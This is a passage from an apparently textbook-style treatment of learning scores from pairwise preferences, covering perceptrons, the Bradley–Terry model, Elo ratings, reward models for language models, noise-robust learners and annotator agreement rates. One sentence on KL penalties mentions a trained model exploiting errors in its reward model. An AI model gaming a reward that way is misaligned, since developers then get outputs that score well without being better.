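These weights put B above A, so they still violate one judgment. After a second pass the weights are (1.21, 1.90), which satisfy all three judgments. The perceptron needed two updates to satisfy them and then stopped. The Bradley–Terry learner needs up to six updates, and it keeps changing the weights afterwards.

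### Elo ratings

The Elo system, long used by chess players, is a learner of this kind. It has one feature per player, as in the earlier test for cycles, and its weights are the players' ratings. The difference vector of a game has 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so the update raises the winner's rating by η(1 − p) and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent (one small downhill step per observation) with a fixed step size.

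Elo ratings use a larger scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The step size is called K, and *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) presents a version with K = 16. A player rated 1,600 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1,400. The stronger player gains about 4 points for a win and loses about 12 for a defeat. On the logistic scale, K = 16 corresponds to η = 0.09.

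Elo ratings never settle completely because the step size stays fixed. This is useful when players improve or decline, since old games gradually lose their influence.

A pairwise learner normally has no bias term, because a constant added to every score cancels when two scores are subtracted. In sports, however, a bias can represent home advantage. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes adding a constant h to the home team's lead, which doesn't cancel because it depends on position in the pair rather than on the team. The same method could measure how much people favour whichever answer they read first.

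### When each method settles

A perceptron stops only if some weights satisfy every judgment. The Bradley–Terry fit has a finite optimum only if none do.

To see why, suppose that w satisfies every judgment. Doubling w doubles every gap, which makes every judgment more probable and lowers the loss. The loss can get as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it, so there are no best weights. Gordan's theorem gives the same result from the other direction. At an optimum the updates have to cancel, which means

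(1 − p₁)Δ₁ + … + (1 − pₙ)Δₙ = 0.

All the coefficients are positive, and by Gordan's theorem such a sum can exist only if no weights satisfy all the judgments.

Neither method settles if players a and b have each beaten the other once and a has also beaten c. The perceptron never stops updating, because the two games between a and b contradict each other. Under the other method, c's best rating is minus infinity, because c has never won and lowering its rating always makes the results more probable.

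| Judgments | Perceptron | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights satisfy all of them | stops | no finite optimum |
| No weights satisfy all, but some satisfy at least one and only tie the rest | never stops | no finite optimum |
| Any weights that satisfy one reverse another | never stops | finite optimum |

The four judgments about articles, which include both "C over B" and "B over C", belong in the last row. The perceptron returned to (0, 0) after every pass. The Bradley–Terry optimum is about (0.42, 0.42), which ranks the articles C, A, B and satisfies three of the four judgments. The reader chose C over B once and B over C once, but the optimum gives "C over B" a probability of 70% because the other two judgments also favour C over B.

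When there is no finite optimum, the weights grow forever, though slowly. If the learner repeats a single judgment with a difference vector of length one and η = 1, the gap between the two items' scores is about 7 after 1,000 updates and 14 after a million. The items may have been in the right order since the first few updates, but the model's confidence keeps rising. After a million updates, it gives the judgment a probability of about 99.9999%, which is absurdly high when the only evidence is one person's answer.

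Training therefore needs a way to limit the weights. One option is regularization, usually by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With λ = 0.1, the single judgment gives a gap of 1.63 and a probability of 84%. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a penalty to score small groups of attempts at a software task from comparisons between them. In groups of eight or fewer, one attempt will often win all its comparisons, and without the penalty its score would be infinite.

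The other option is to stop training early, while the weight vector is still short. Accuracy on held-out judgments is a poor way to choose when to stop, because the vector can grow longer without changing the order of the items. Held-out logistic loss works better because it penalizes overconfidence. If the opposite judgment is right, the loss is 2.3 for a prediction of 90% and 6.9 for a prediction of 99.9%.

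A different loss can also prevent the growth. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a method that minimizes (gap − 1)², partly because the logistic loss overfits when people always give the same answer. The method's update is proportional to 1 − gap, so it shrinks any gap larger than 1.

### What a score gap means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring a to b are e^(s(a) − s(b)). A score gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means 7.4 to 1. Adding gaps multiplies odds, so if people prefer a to b by 3 to 1 and b to c by 3 to 1, the model predicts 9 to 1 for a over c.

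The graded update learns these odds because it balances wins against losses. If a beats b in a share q of their games, the average change in a's rating per game is proportional to

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p,

which is zero when the predicted probability matches the actual one. A perceptron with one feature per player can't do this. With a step size of one, its gap between two players who meet only each other is always −2, 0 or 2, whether the better player wins 60% of the games or 99%. Perceptron scores carry only an order, and even that order can change with the latest upset.

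The exact odds depend on using the logistic function. In *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mao (2018) presents Thurstone's model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution instead, as the main alternative. In the example with two steps of 3 to 1, Thurstone's model predicts about 10 to 1, so the difference is usually small.

A more serious limitation is that odds measure how reliably people prefer one item, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers an article to the same article with a typo, so the score gap may be 4 or 5. Two very different articles may split readers evenly and get a gap of zero, even if each reader has a strong preference. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates the effect on training with an example in which the model gives one correct preference a probability of about 50% and another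 about 8%. The second therefore gets nearly twice the update, even though it compares two solutions of almost equal value. If the true values are known, one can multiply each update by a function of the difference in value.

### When the score becomes a reward

A program that only sorts articles doesn't need the sizes of the gaps between scores. They matter when a developer trains another model to get the highest average score.

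Suppose a writing program can work in two styles. One always produces articles like A, and the other produces articles like C half the time and like B the other half. The reader prefers C to A and A to B. The weights (5, 3) and (3, 5) both satisfy all three judgments, but they favour different styles.

| Weights | Score of C | Score of A | Score of B | Always A | Half C, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
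| (5, 3) | 19 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| (3, 5) | 21 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 17 |

A perceptron would stop at either vector, so its guarantee doesn't determine which style the program will learn. Bradley–Terry scores give a reason to choose between the two, because a small gap between C and A means readers often disagree about that pair. But maximizing the average score still treats these gaps, which are log-odds, as amounts of benefit, and the judgments alone can't justify that.

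Multiplying all the scores by the same number also matters in practice. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, partly to stop the new model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The best policy then has a simple form, which Raheja and Pochhi give as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1. With the weights (1, 1), the trained model writes C 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%. With (2, 2), which rank the articles identically, it writes C 87% of the time and B less than 2%. Choosing β therefore also means choosing how much each point of reward is worth.

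### How developers train reward models

Developers build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a single number. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the output at the final token and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. By the final token, the network has read the whole question and answer.

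*CRISP* (2026) uses this method to judge cultural propriety. Training adjusts the whole network, including an output layer that starts with random weights. The score includes a bias, which cancels in every comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the same loss with a much larger network, and *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for two models that ranked first and seventh on a leading benchmark. *OR Else* (2026) needs less computation because it freezes the language model and trains only a small network on top.

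| Reward model | Size of the language model (parameters) | Pairs per update | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRISP* | 0.6 and 4 billion | 32 | 2 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72 billion | 256 | 1 |
| *Skywork-Reward* | 8 and 27 billion | 128 | 2 |
| *OR Else* | 1 billion, frozen | 8 | 3 |

One to three passes are very few compared with the hundreds or thousands that a perceptron may need. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a single pass worked better than longer training. A likely reason is that the training loss has no optimum to reach. A network with billions of parameters can fit almost any consistent set of judgments, so further passes mostly increase its confidence in pairs it already ranks correctly, or make it memorize odd ones.

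Reward models have improved a lot, though their loss has changed little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 2024 Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 70.1 across seven benchmarks, while its 2025 successor with the same base averages 85.8. Both are Bradley–Terry models, but the newer project concentrated on collecting and checking more judgments, which probably explains most of the gain.

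Some developers modify the loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) multiplies each pair's loss by how strongly the annotator preferred the better answer. It cites earlier work in which this scaled loss beat both the plain loss and one with a required margin. The scaling recovers some of the information about the size of the preference that a bare judgment lacks. The same project also trains generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before they score it.

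*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a shopping company's language model, warns that reward model scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the reliability of its probabilities and its effect on later training, rather than reading its raw scores as absolute utilities.

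### Which perceptron results still apply

If developers freeze the language model and train only a linear output, the model's activations at the final token are a fixed feature vector, and all the results about linear scores apply. Perceptron updates would stop after at most D²/γ² mistakes if the judgments were separable, and the weights would stay bounded if they weren't. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so training with its updates can't get stuck in a local optimum. These results don't cover the small network in *OR Else*, because it has a hidden layer, even though the language model below it is frozen.

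Most of the perceptron's guarantees fail once training also changes the features. The convergence proof compares the learner with one fixed vector u. If the difference vectors change, a u that fits the current features may not fit later ones, and earlier progress toward u may be lost. The boundedness theorem requires a finite set of difference vectors, but changing features can keep producing new ones. The loss is no longer convex, and averaging the weights of several networks no longer averages their scores.

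Results that don't depend on how the learner works still hold, such as the guarantee that few mistakes in a single pass mean few errors on new judgments. However, no theorem limits the number of mistakes in advance. As in Tesauro's mirrored network, the network still gives each answer a single score, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

Freezing the features makes it easier to study what the judgments contribute. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear outputs on the frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the outputs on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of questions and answers.

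| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. If the two items in every training pair have the same value for some feature, the loss can't determine that feature's weight, and connectivity is zero if the feature matters in the test. The first two datasets concentrate on safety and cover general questions poorly, which fits their lower accuracy. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it comes from the same source as the test. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

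### Hinge losses in current use

The most direct comparison of losses for reward models is in *Skywork-Reward*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter network with each of eight losses and measured how often it scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 |
| Focal loss, which gives more weight to hard pairs | 93.6 |
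| Hinge | 93.3 |
| Squared distance from a required gap | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy on each answer separately | 87.6 |

The hinge loss is only half a point behind and is slightly ahead on the safety tasks, so the result gives little reason to prefer either loss. The difference is much larger for the loss in the last row, which requires every preferred answer to score above zero and every rejected answer to score below zero, even when they answer different questions. Learners with cut-off scores have the same problem.

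Hinge losses are also used to train language models directly on judgments, without a separate reward model. RePO, a method by Wu and colleagues, defines the gap as the difference between two answers' average log-probabilities per token. If the gap is below a threshold γ, RePO makes a full update; otherwise, it makes none. This is the perceptron with a threshold, applied to a neural network. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares the answers with those of a reference model, RePO reached win rates of 51.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 66.6% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results are comparable to those of SimPO, the corresponding method with a logistic loss. SimPO's own results had improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and its updates became closer to all-or-nothing.

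RePO skipped 48% of the pairs after 200 training steps and 58% after 400. Wu and colleagues see this as useful filtering, since pairs that the model already ranks clearly no longer affect it. But the method depends heavily on γ. Raising γ improves the answers at first, then makes them worse even as the gaps keep growing.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tests a loss that is even closer to the original perceptron because it penalizes a pair only if the model ranks it the wrong way round. Removing this condition, so that the loss keeps pushing correctly ranked pairs apart, lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 39.75% to 36.56%. This comparison leaves out the logistic loss, whose updates shrink as the gap grows. Overall, the paper finds no consistent benefit from the condition. Training the model to imitate the best answer mattered far more. Without this training,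 the model solved only 6.69% of the problems at the first attempt.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

The odds people give may not fit any set of scores. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley–Terry model fit the results poorly, even though each program's strength was presumably stable.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, with each compared pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This divergence measures how badly one probability approximates another and is zero only if they are equal. Fitting the model to enough data therefore recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare, provided the model is right. If it is wrong, the result is a compromise that favours the most frequent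 pairs.

Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with 90% probability. No scores fit this, because odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and for b over c would imply odds of 81 to 1 for a over c.

| How often people compare a with c | Predicted chance of a over b | Predicted chance of a over c |
|---|---|---|
| As often as the other pairs | 84% | 96% |
| Ten times as often | 76% | 91% |

Nobody's preferences changed between the two rows. Only the choice of questions did.

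In an experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of true probabilities so that no scores fitted them, while keeping the best compromise the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that compromise. The predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, down from 10.2 with less data. The average error was 2.8 points when some set of scores did fit the true probabilities. More data can't remove the part of the error that comes from the model.

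They also note that the model is right if, for each question, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a good writer and a poor one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good writer produces it than the poor one does. Edits break this condition, because when someone improves a draft, the preferred answer depends on the rejected one. The judgments can still be correct, but the scores may not give the right odds.

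Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found that this training can greatly distort a model's probabilities even when the judgments are truthful. Their language model predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot pushing a cube, and its estimates of the chance of an accident were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. A judge then compared pairs of possible outcomes and chose whichever was closer to what had happened. Bradley–Terry training on these choices moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation under the given conditions.

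An outcome that never happens can still win many comparisons by resembling one that does. The model learned how often each outcome won, but its developers wanted to know how often each occurred. Shi and colleagues correctly predicted where the model would end up by calculating the optimum of the loss before training, so more comparisons wouldn't have helped. When they replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with one that used the judge's actual rule, training on the same comparisons moved no more than 1.4 points to outcomes that never happen.

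## How noisy judgments limit what can be learned

Whether more judgments help depends on what kind of errors people make. Suppose readers should compare two articles by quality alone. They might pick the wrong one at a constant rate, say in one comparison out of ten, because they are tired or click the wrong button. They might err mostly when the two articles are almost equally good. Or they might share a bias, such as a preference for long articles.

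### Random errors, close calls and shared bias

Mao analyses constant errors with a model called noisy sorting, in which the better of two items wins with probability 1/2 + λ, whichever items they are. After N random comparisons among n items, even the best method leaves a number of pairs in the wrong order that is proportional to

n³ / (Nλ²),

as long as N is large enough for this to be below n². More data therefore removes the harm, since doubling N halves the number of wrong pairs. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the same accuracy takes four times as many judgments. At 40% it takes sixteen times as many.

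In the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, people err more often when two items have close scores. Under Bradley–Terry, a score gap of 0.1 gives 47.5% errors, and telling this from a coin toss takes on the order of 1/0.025², or 1,600, direct comparisons. Enough data still overcomes these errors, because the better item always wins more than half the time. Putting two nearly equal items in the wrong order also does little harm. The errors are even useful, because their frequency can be used to estimate the size of the gaps, which would be impossible if the error rate were the same for every pair.

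More data doesn't remove a bias that all the readers share. Suppose an article's features are its number of correct statements and its length in hundreds of words. Each correct statement should count for one point and length for nothing, but readers unconsciously add half a point per hundred words. They then prefer an article with three correct statements and 600 words to one with four correct statements and 200 words, by 6 points to 5. Their judgments are consistent, so a perceptron finds weights that satisfy them all and stops updating. More judgments only make the weight on length more precise. Random errors are easier to notice, because they usually keep the perceptron from ever completing a pass through the data without mistakes.

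One remedy for a bias toward longer articles is to compare only articles of equal length. Length then cancels in every difference vector, so if the weight on length starts at zero, it stays there. But this also prevents the learner from picking up a preference for longer articles that readers hold for good reason, and the judgments alone can't distinguish such a preference from a bias.

### Errors that depend on the pair

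Programs that clean up noisy judgments usually assume that every judgment is equally likely to be wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They trained simulated robots to walk or run using comparisons from a program with access to the true rewards, after reversing some of its answers. The robots learned with RIME, a method that keeps judgments close to its own predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. The table gives the final reward, averaged over five runs, when 30% of the judgments were wrong.

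| Which judgments were wrong | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the learner scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors on close pairs did more damage than random errors for two of the robots and less for the walker. The standard deviations range from 83 to 228, so only the largest differences mean much. A filter like RIME probably misses errors on close pairs because they don't look surprising. In the half-cheetah task, at least one of three methods without a filter beat RIME in 94% of the settings. The figures for the walker and the quadruped, 63% and 56%, count less against RIME because a method no better than its three rivals would lose to at least one of them 75% of the time.

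The errors on pairs that the learner scored almost equally were more severe than Bradley–Terry errors. Li and colleagues reversed every judgment in the affected group, so more data can't correct the errors. People who are merely unsure about close pairs would still be right at least half the time.

A judge's error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm learning. The same paper also used AI models as judges to compare images. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, yet the learner reached a reward of −201. With random errors at the same rate, it reached only −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. In a harder football task, the same model erred about as often and the learner failed.

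### What constant errors do to a perceptron

Take 10,000 judgments with difference vectors of length at most 2, and suppose that some unit-length weight vector satisfies them all with a gap of at least 0.1. Without noise, a perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes. Now reverse a random 10% of the judgments. Each reversed judgment has a gap of −0.1 or lower, so its hinge loss is at least 0.2, and the total loss L is at least 200. The hinge-loss bound then becomes

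((2 + √(0.1 × 200)) / 0.1)² ≈ 4,190.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give a slightly tighter form, which bounds the mistakes here at 3,117. Both figures are best cases because they assume every reversed pair was close. If the reversed pairs had gaps of 0.5 on average, L would be 600 and the first bound would be about 9,500, too close to the total of 10,000 judgments to be of much use.

Some of these mistakes are harmless, because even perfect weights would contradict the 1,000 reversed judgments. If the learner's weights put a share e of all pairs in the wrong order, they contradict a share 0.1 + 0.8e of new judgments. As the number of judgments in a single pass grows, the bound on mistakes falls towards 20% in the best case, so e is at most 12.5% on average. If a share q of judgments is reversed, the limit on e is q/(1 − 2q). This reaches 50% when q is 25%, so beyond that point the bound doesn't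 guarantee that the perceptron orders pairs better than chance.

The weights after the last update are especially sensitive to noise. Suppose people compare only two items, which differ by one in a single feature. A perceptron that starts at zero can then only have the weight −1, 0 or 1. As in the earlier example of noisy clicks on two pages, one wrong judgment moves a correct weight back to 0, however many correct ones came before. In the long run, the learner is in each state for the following shares of the time.

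| Wrong judgments | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 62% | 27% | 11% | 0.51 |

The last weight is no more reliable after a million judgments than after a thousand. The average weight settles at a positive value, so after enough judgments it almost certainly gives the right order. Averaging usually helps with many different pairs too, but it can't fully fix the update rule. Perfect weights disagree only with the wrong judgments, so every update moves them in a wrong direction.

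### Update rules that allow for errors

A learner that knows the error rate q can cancel this effect by updating after every judgment. It adds (1 − q)Δ when its prediction disagrees with the judgment and qΔ when it agrees. If q is 10% and the weights order a pair correctly, then on average nine judgments out of ten push the weights by 0.1Δ in the right direction and one pushes them by 0.9Δ in the wrong direction, so the pushes cancel. If the weights order the pair wrongly, the average push is (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1)Δ = 0.8Δ in the right direction.

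Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, build on this idea in an algorithm they call the Perspectron. Up to a constant factor in the step size η, it updates

w ← w + ηcΔ / (|w · Δ| + γ),

where c is q after a correct prediction and 1 − q after a mistake. The division gives more weight to pairs that the current weights score almost equally. Without it, pairs with large gaps would dominate the training.

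Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit Bylander (1994) and Blum and colleagues (1998) with efficient methods for constant error rates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed the Perspectron for bounded noise, also called Massart noise, in which each pair has its own error rate, up to a limit q below 50%. Equivalently, a share q of the judgments is selected at random, and an opponent may falsify any of those. Learning is harder than under constant noise at rate q because the errors no longer cancel neatly, even though the opponent can only lower the error rate. No efficient method for bounded noise had a useful guarantee until 2019.

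*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) presents an independently developed method with essentially the same guarantee as the Perspectron. Both methods need on the order of 1/(γ²ε²) examples to learn a scoring function that contradicts at most a share q + ε of new ones. Both assume vectors of length at most one, so difference vectors of length 2 have to be halved, which reduces a margin of 0.1 to 0.05. With ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new methods need 160,000 judgments, while the best earlier method needed 1.3 billion. With unlimited computing time, about 8,000 would be enough. There is evidence that efficient methods need at least about 16,000, so they might close most of the gap between 160,000 and 8,000, but not all of it.

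The guarantee is weak because it depends on the highest error rate on any pair. Suppose people misjudge 40% of the close pairs, which make up a tenth of all pairs, and never misjudge the rest. Perfect weights would contradict 4% of the judgments, but the guarantee allows the learner to contradict slightly more than 40%. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite strong evidence that no efficient method can always do better. For Bradley–Terry judgments, whose error rate can come close to 50%, the guarantee is nearly worthless.

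Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm for cases where the maximum error rate is a known function of the score gap. Its guarantee replaces q with the average of this maximum over all pairs, but it needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting also works if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The second algorithm's guarantee still holds if they err less often than the model predicts, whatever the pattern of their errors.

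Learning becomes much easier if the features follow a normal distribution. *Linear Label Ranking with Bounded Noise* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that ranks k alternatives, such as types of advertisement, for users described by d normally distributed features. Each alternative's score is the dot product of its own weight vector and the user's features. The learner sees noisy rankings in which any two alternatives are in the wrong order with probability at most q. It splits every ranking into pairs, learns a linear rule for each pair of alternatives, then looks for k weight vectors whose differences match these rules.

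On average, the resulting ranking has at most a share ε of its pairs in the wrong order, compared with the true ranking. It therefore avoids the error of q in the general guarantee. The number of rankings it needs is on the order of

d log k / (ε(1 − 2q)⁶).

Because of the sixth power, 10% errors multiply this number by about 4 compared with no noise, and 30% errors multiply it by 244. The result also doesn't extend to arbitrary features. With only two alternatives, the task is the same as learning a linear classifier under bounded noise, so the evidence against efficient methods applies here too.

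### Errors of any kind

If the wrong judgments can form any pattern, it may be impossible to find a good scoring function efficiently, even when a nearly perfect one exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves this for classification. Suppose a rule of the form "yes if all of these features are present" fits 99% of the examples. A linear classifier can express this rule, but finding a linear classifier that gets even 51% of the examples right is NP-hard. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50.

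This result carries over to pairwise judgments because any vector can be written as the difference between two items' feature vectors. Adding a reference item whose features are all zero turns a classification task into a set of pairwise judgments. An example x labeled "yes" becomes the judgment that x is better than the reference item, and one labeled "no" becomes the opposite judgment. The difference vectors are x and −x, so a weight vector satisfies a judgment exactly when it classifies the example correctly. If the classifier has a bias, one extra feature can represent it, with the value 1 for every example and 0 for the reference item. An efficient method for finding nearly best scores from pairs would therefore also solve the classification problem. The judgments need not contain cycles, since they all compare an example with the reference item.

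Learning remains hard even with more flexible scores. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the NP-hardness result to learners that may use polynomials of any fixed degree. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) covers learners that may return any classifier. Under the additional assumption that certain random logic problems are hard, it shows that even getting within a large factor of the best linear classifier's error rate is hard.

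These worst-case results rely on carefully constructed data, so they don't imply that a hinge-loss or Bradley–Terry learner will fail on ordinary judgments. They do explain why any guarantee for such a learner requires some assumption about the errors. A wide margin is one such assumption, but even with it, the best methods known for arbitrary errors take time that grows exponentially as the margin or the permitted excess error shrinks.

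### How often people agree

In recent datasets, people often disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to establish that this difference is real, but it fits the idea that close calls are less reliable.

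*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides stronger evidence for that idea. Twenty graduate students compared pairs of AI answers, and different students saw each pair in its two possible orders. The two judgments were inconsistent for 14.5% of the pairs in an easy set and 33.2% in a hard one.

Agreement between people varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier datasets. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

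Agreement rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted, so they are hard to interpret when a paper doesn't explain how it counted them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas and gave the same answer 44.0% of the time. Most of their disagreements involved a tie, and if only choosing opposite winners counts as disagreement, they agreed 90.0% of the time.

The paper on research reports treats its 71.4% as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. This is too pessimistic. Suppose a share p of people prefer the better-liked item in a pair. Two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², but a model that always picks the better-liked item agrees with a random person with probability p, which is never lower. If p is the same for all pairs, an agreement rate of A gives a ceiling of

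(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If people instead agree completely about some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling is A. The true ceiling is between these two values.

| Agreement between two judgments | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| 80.0% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

The model for research reports reached 65.7%, so it may have 6 or 17 points left to gain. If the test labels are majority votes of three experts, the highest possible ceiling rises to 92%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, and people repeated those preferences 73.9% of the time. The model may still have room to improve, because the same calculation gives a ceiling that could be as high as 85%.

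*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, makes a similar mistake. It takes the average share of raters who voted with the majority, 74.1%, as the accuracy of a typical person, and calls any model accuracy above 78% suspect. But each rater's own vote counts toward that majority. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% on this measure, so the raters' agreement was only modestly better than chance. If 69% of potential raters preferred the same design in each pair, the measure would also be about 74%, but a model that always picked that design would match the majority of five raters 82% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% would not be suspect.

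### Judging the same pair again

If each person errs independently 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only when at least three of them err. The probability is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16.3%.

| Judgments per pair | Majority wrong at 30% errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% |
| 9 | 9.9% |
| 15 | 5.0% |

This is a clear improvement, but the same five judgments could have covered five different pairs. A majority of five raises λ from 0.2 to about 0.337 but divides the number of pairs by five, so Nλ² falls. Mao's formula, if one ignores its unknown constant, suggests that the number of wrongly ordered pairs then grows by a factor of about 1.8. New pairs are therefore the better choice when they cost nothing extra. If a pair already has five judgments, a learner that can handle noise should use all five separately, since a vote of 3 to 2 is weaker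 evidence than a vote of 5 to 0.

Judging each pair several times is better when new pairs take a lot of work to make, such as running a robot or writing two reports. By the same formula, five judgments per pair beat one when making a new pair takes more work than about 1.2 judgments. Repetition also helps a learner that handles noise badly. When 30% of judgments are wrong, the hinge-loss bound guarantees nothing about a perceptron's accuracy. With majority votes of five, it guarantees at best that the perceptron misorders no more than about 24% of pairs on average. Repetition also improves test sets, because cleaner labels make it easier to see how good a model is.

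An efficient learner can combine both approaches. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, study a program that proposes a complete ranking and asks the user to point out a mistake. If answers are correct with probability p, the program needs about 1/(1 − H(p)) times as many questions as it would without noise, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This factor is 1.9 for 10% errors and 8.4 for 30%. At 30%, ranking fifty paintings takes roughly 1,800 questions instead of 214, ignoring smaller terms. The program uses most of its questions to find a few likely rankings, and repeats a question many times only to confirm the final choice.

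Repeating judgments helps least when the two items are close in quality. Taking the majority of five judgments reduces an error rate of 12% to 1.4%, but it reduces an error rate of 47.5% only to about 45%. Some developers drop such close pairs. For *HPSv3* (2025), a scoring model for images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the data, and the developers trained only on pairs with an agreement confidence above 95%. This gives clean labels but discards evidence about which images are almost equally good. *UrbanAlign* (2026) measured how much disagreement remains after voting. It randomly split the people who had compared street photographs into two groups, and the groups' majorities agreed on 83.5% of pairs on average.

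Collecting more votes per pair doesn't correct a bias that most judges share, and it makes the wrong label look more certain. If 60% of people prefer a longer but worse answer, the majority vote will favor it 68% of the time with five judges, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101.

Comparing groups of judges can reveal a bias that one group shares. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined pairs of AI answers that two experts and two crowdworkers had judged. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Two people per group are too few to show that experts and crowdworkers judge differently, because four people who each erred independently 18% of the time would produce about the same figure, leaving ties aside.

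AI judges can share biases too, and their agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, considerably more than people did. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges chose the answer that used personal information substantially more often than the users did. Asking several similar models to vote would probably reinforce that preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small set of checked ones brought almost no improvement, but adding carefully selected and checked pairs helped. Each human-checked judgment cost between 10 and 70 cents, so people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which were used to guide the automatic selection of the rest.

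## How intransitive judgments limit what can be learned

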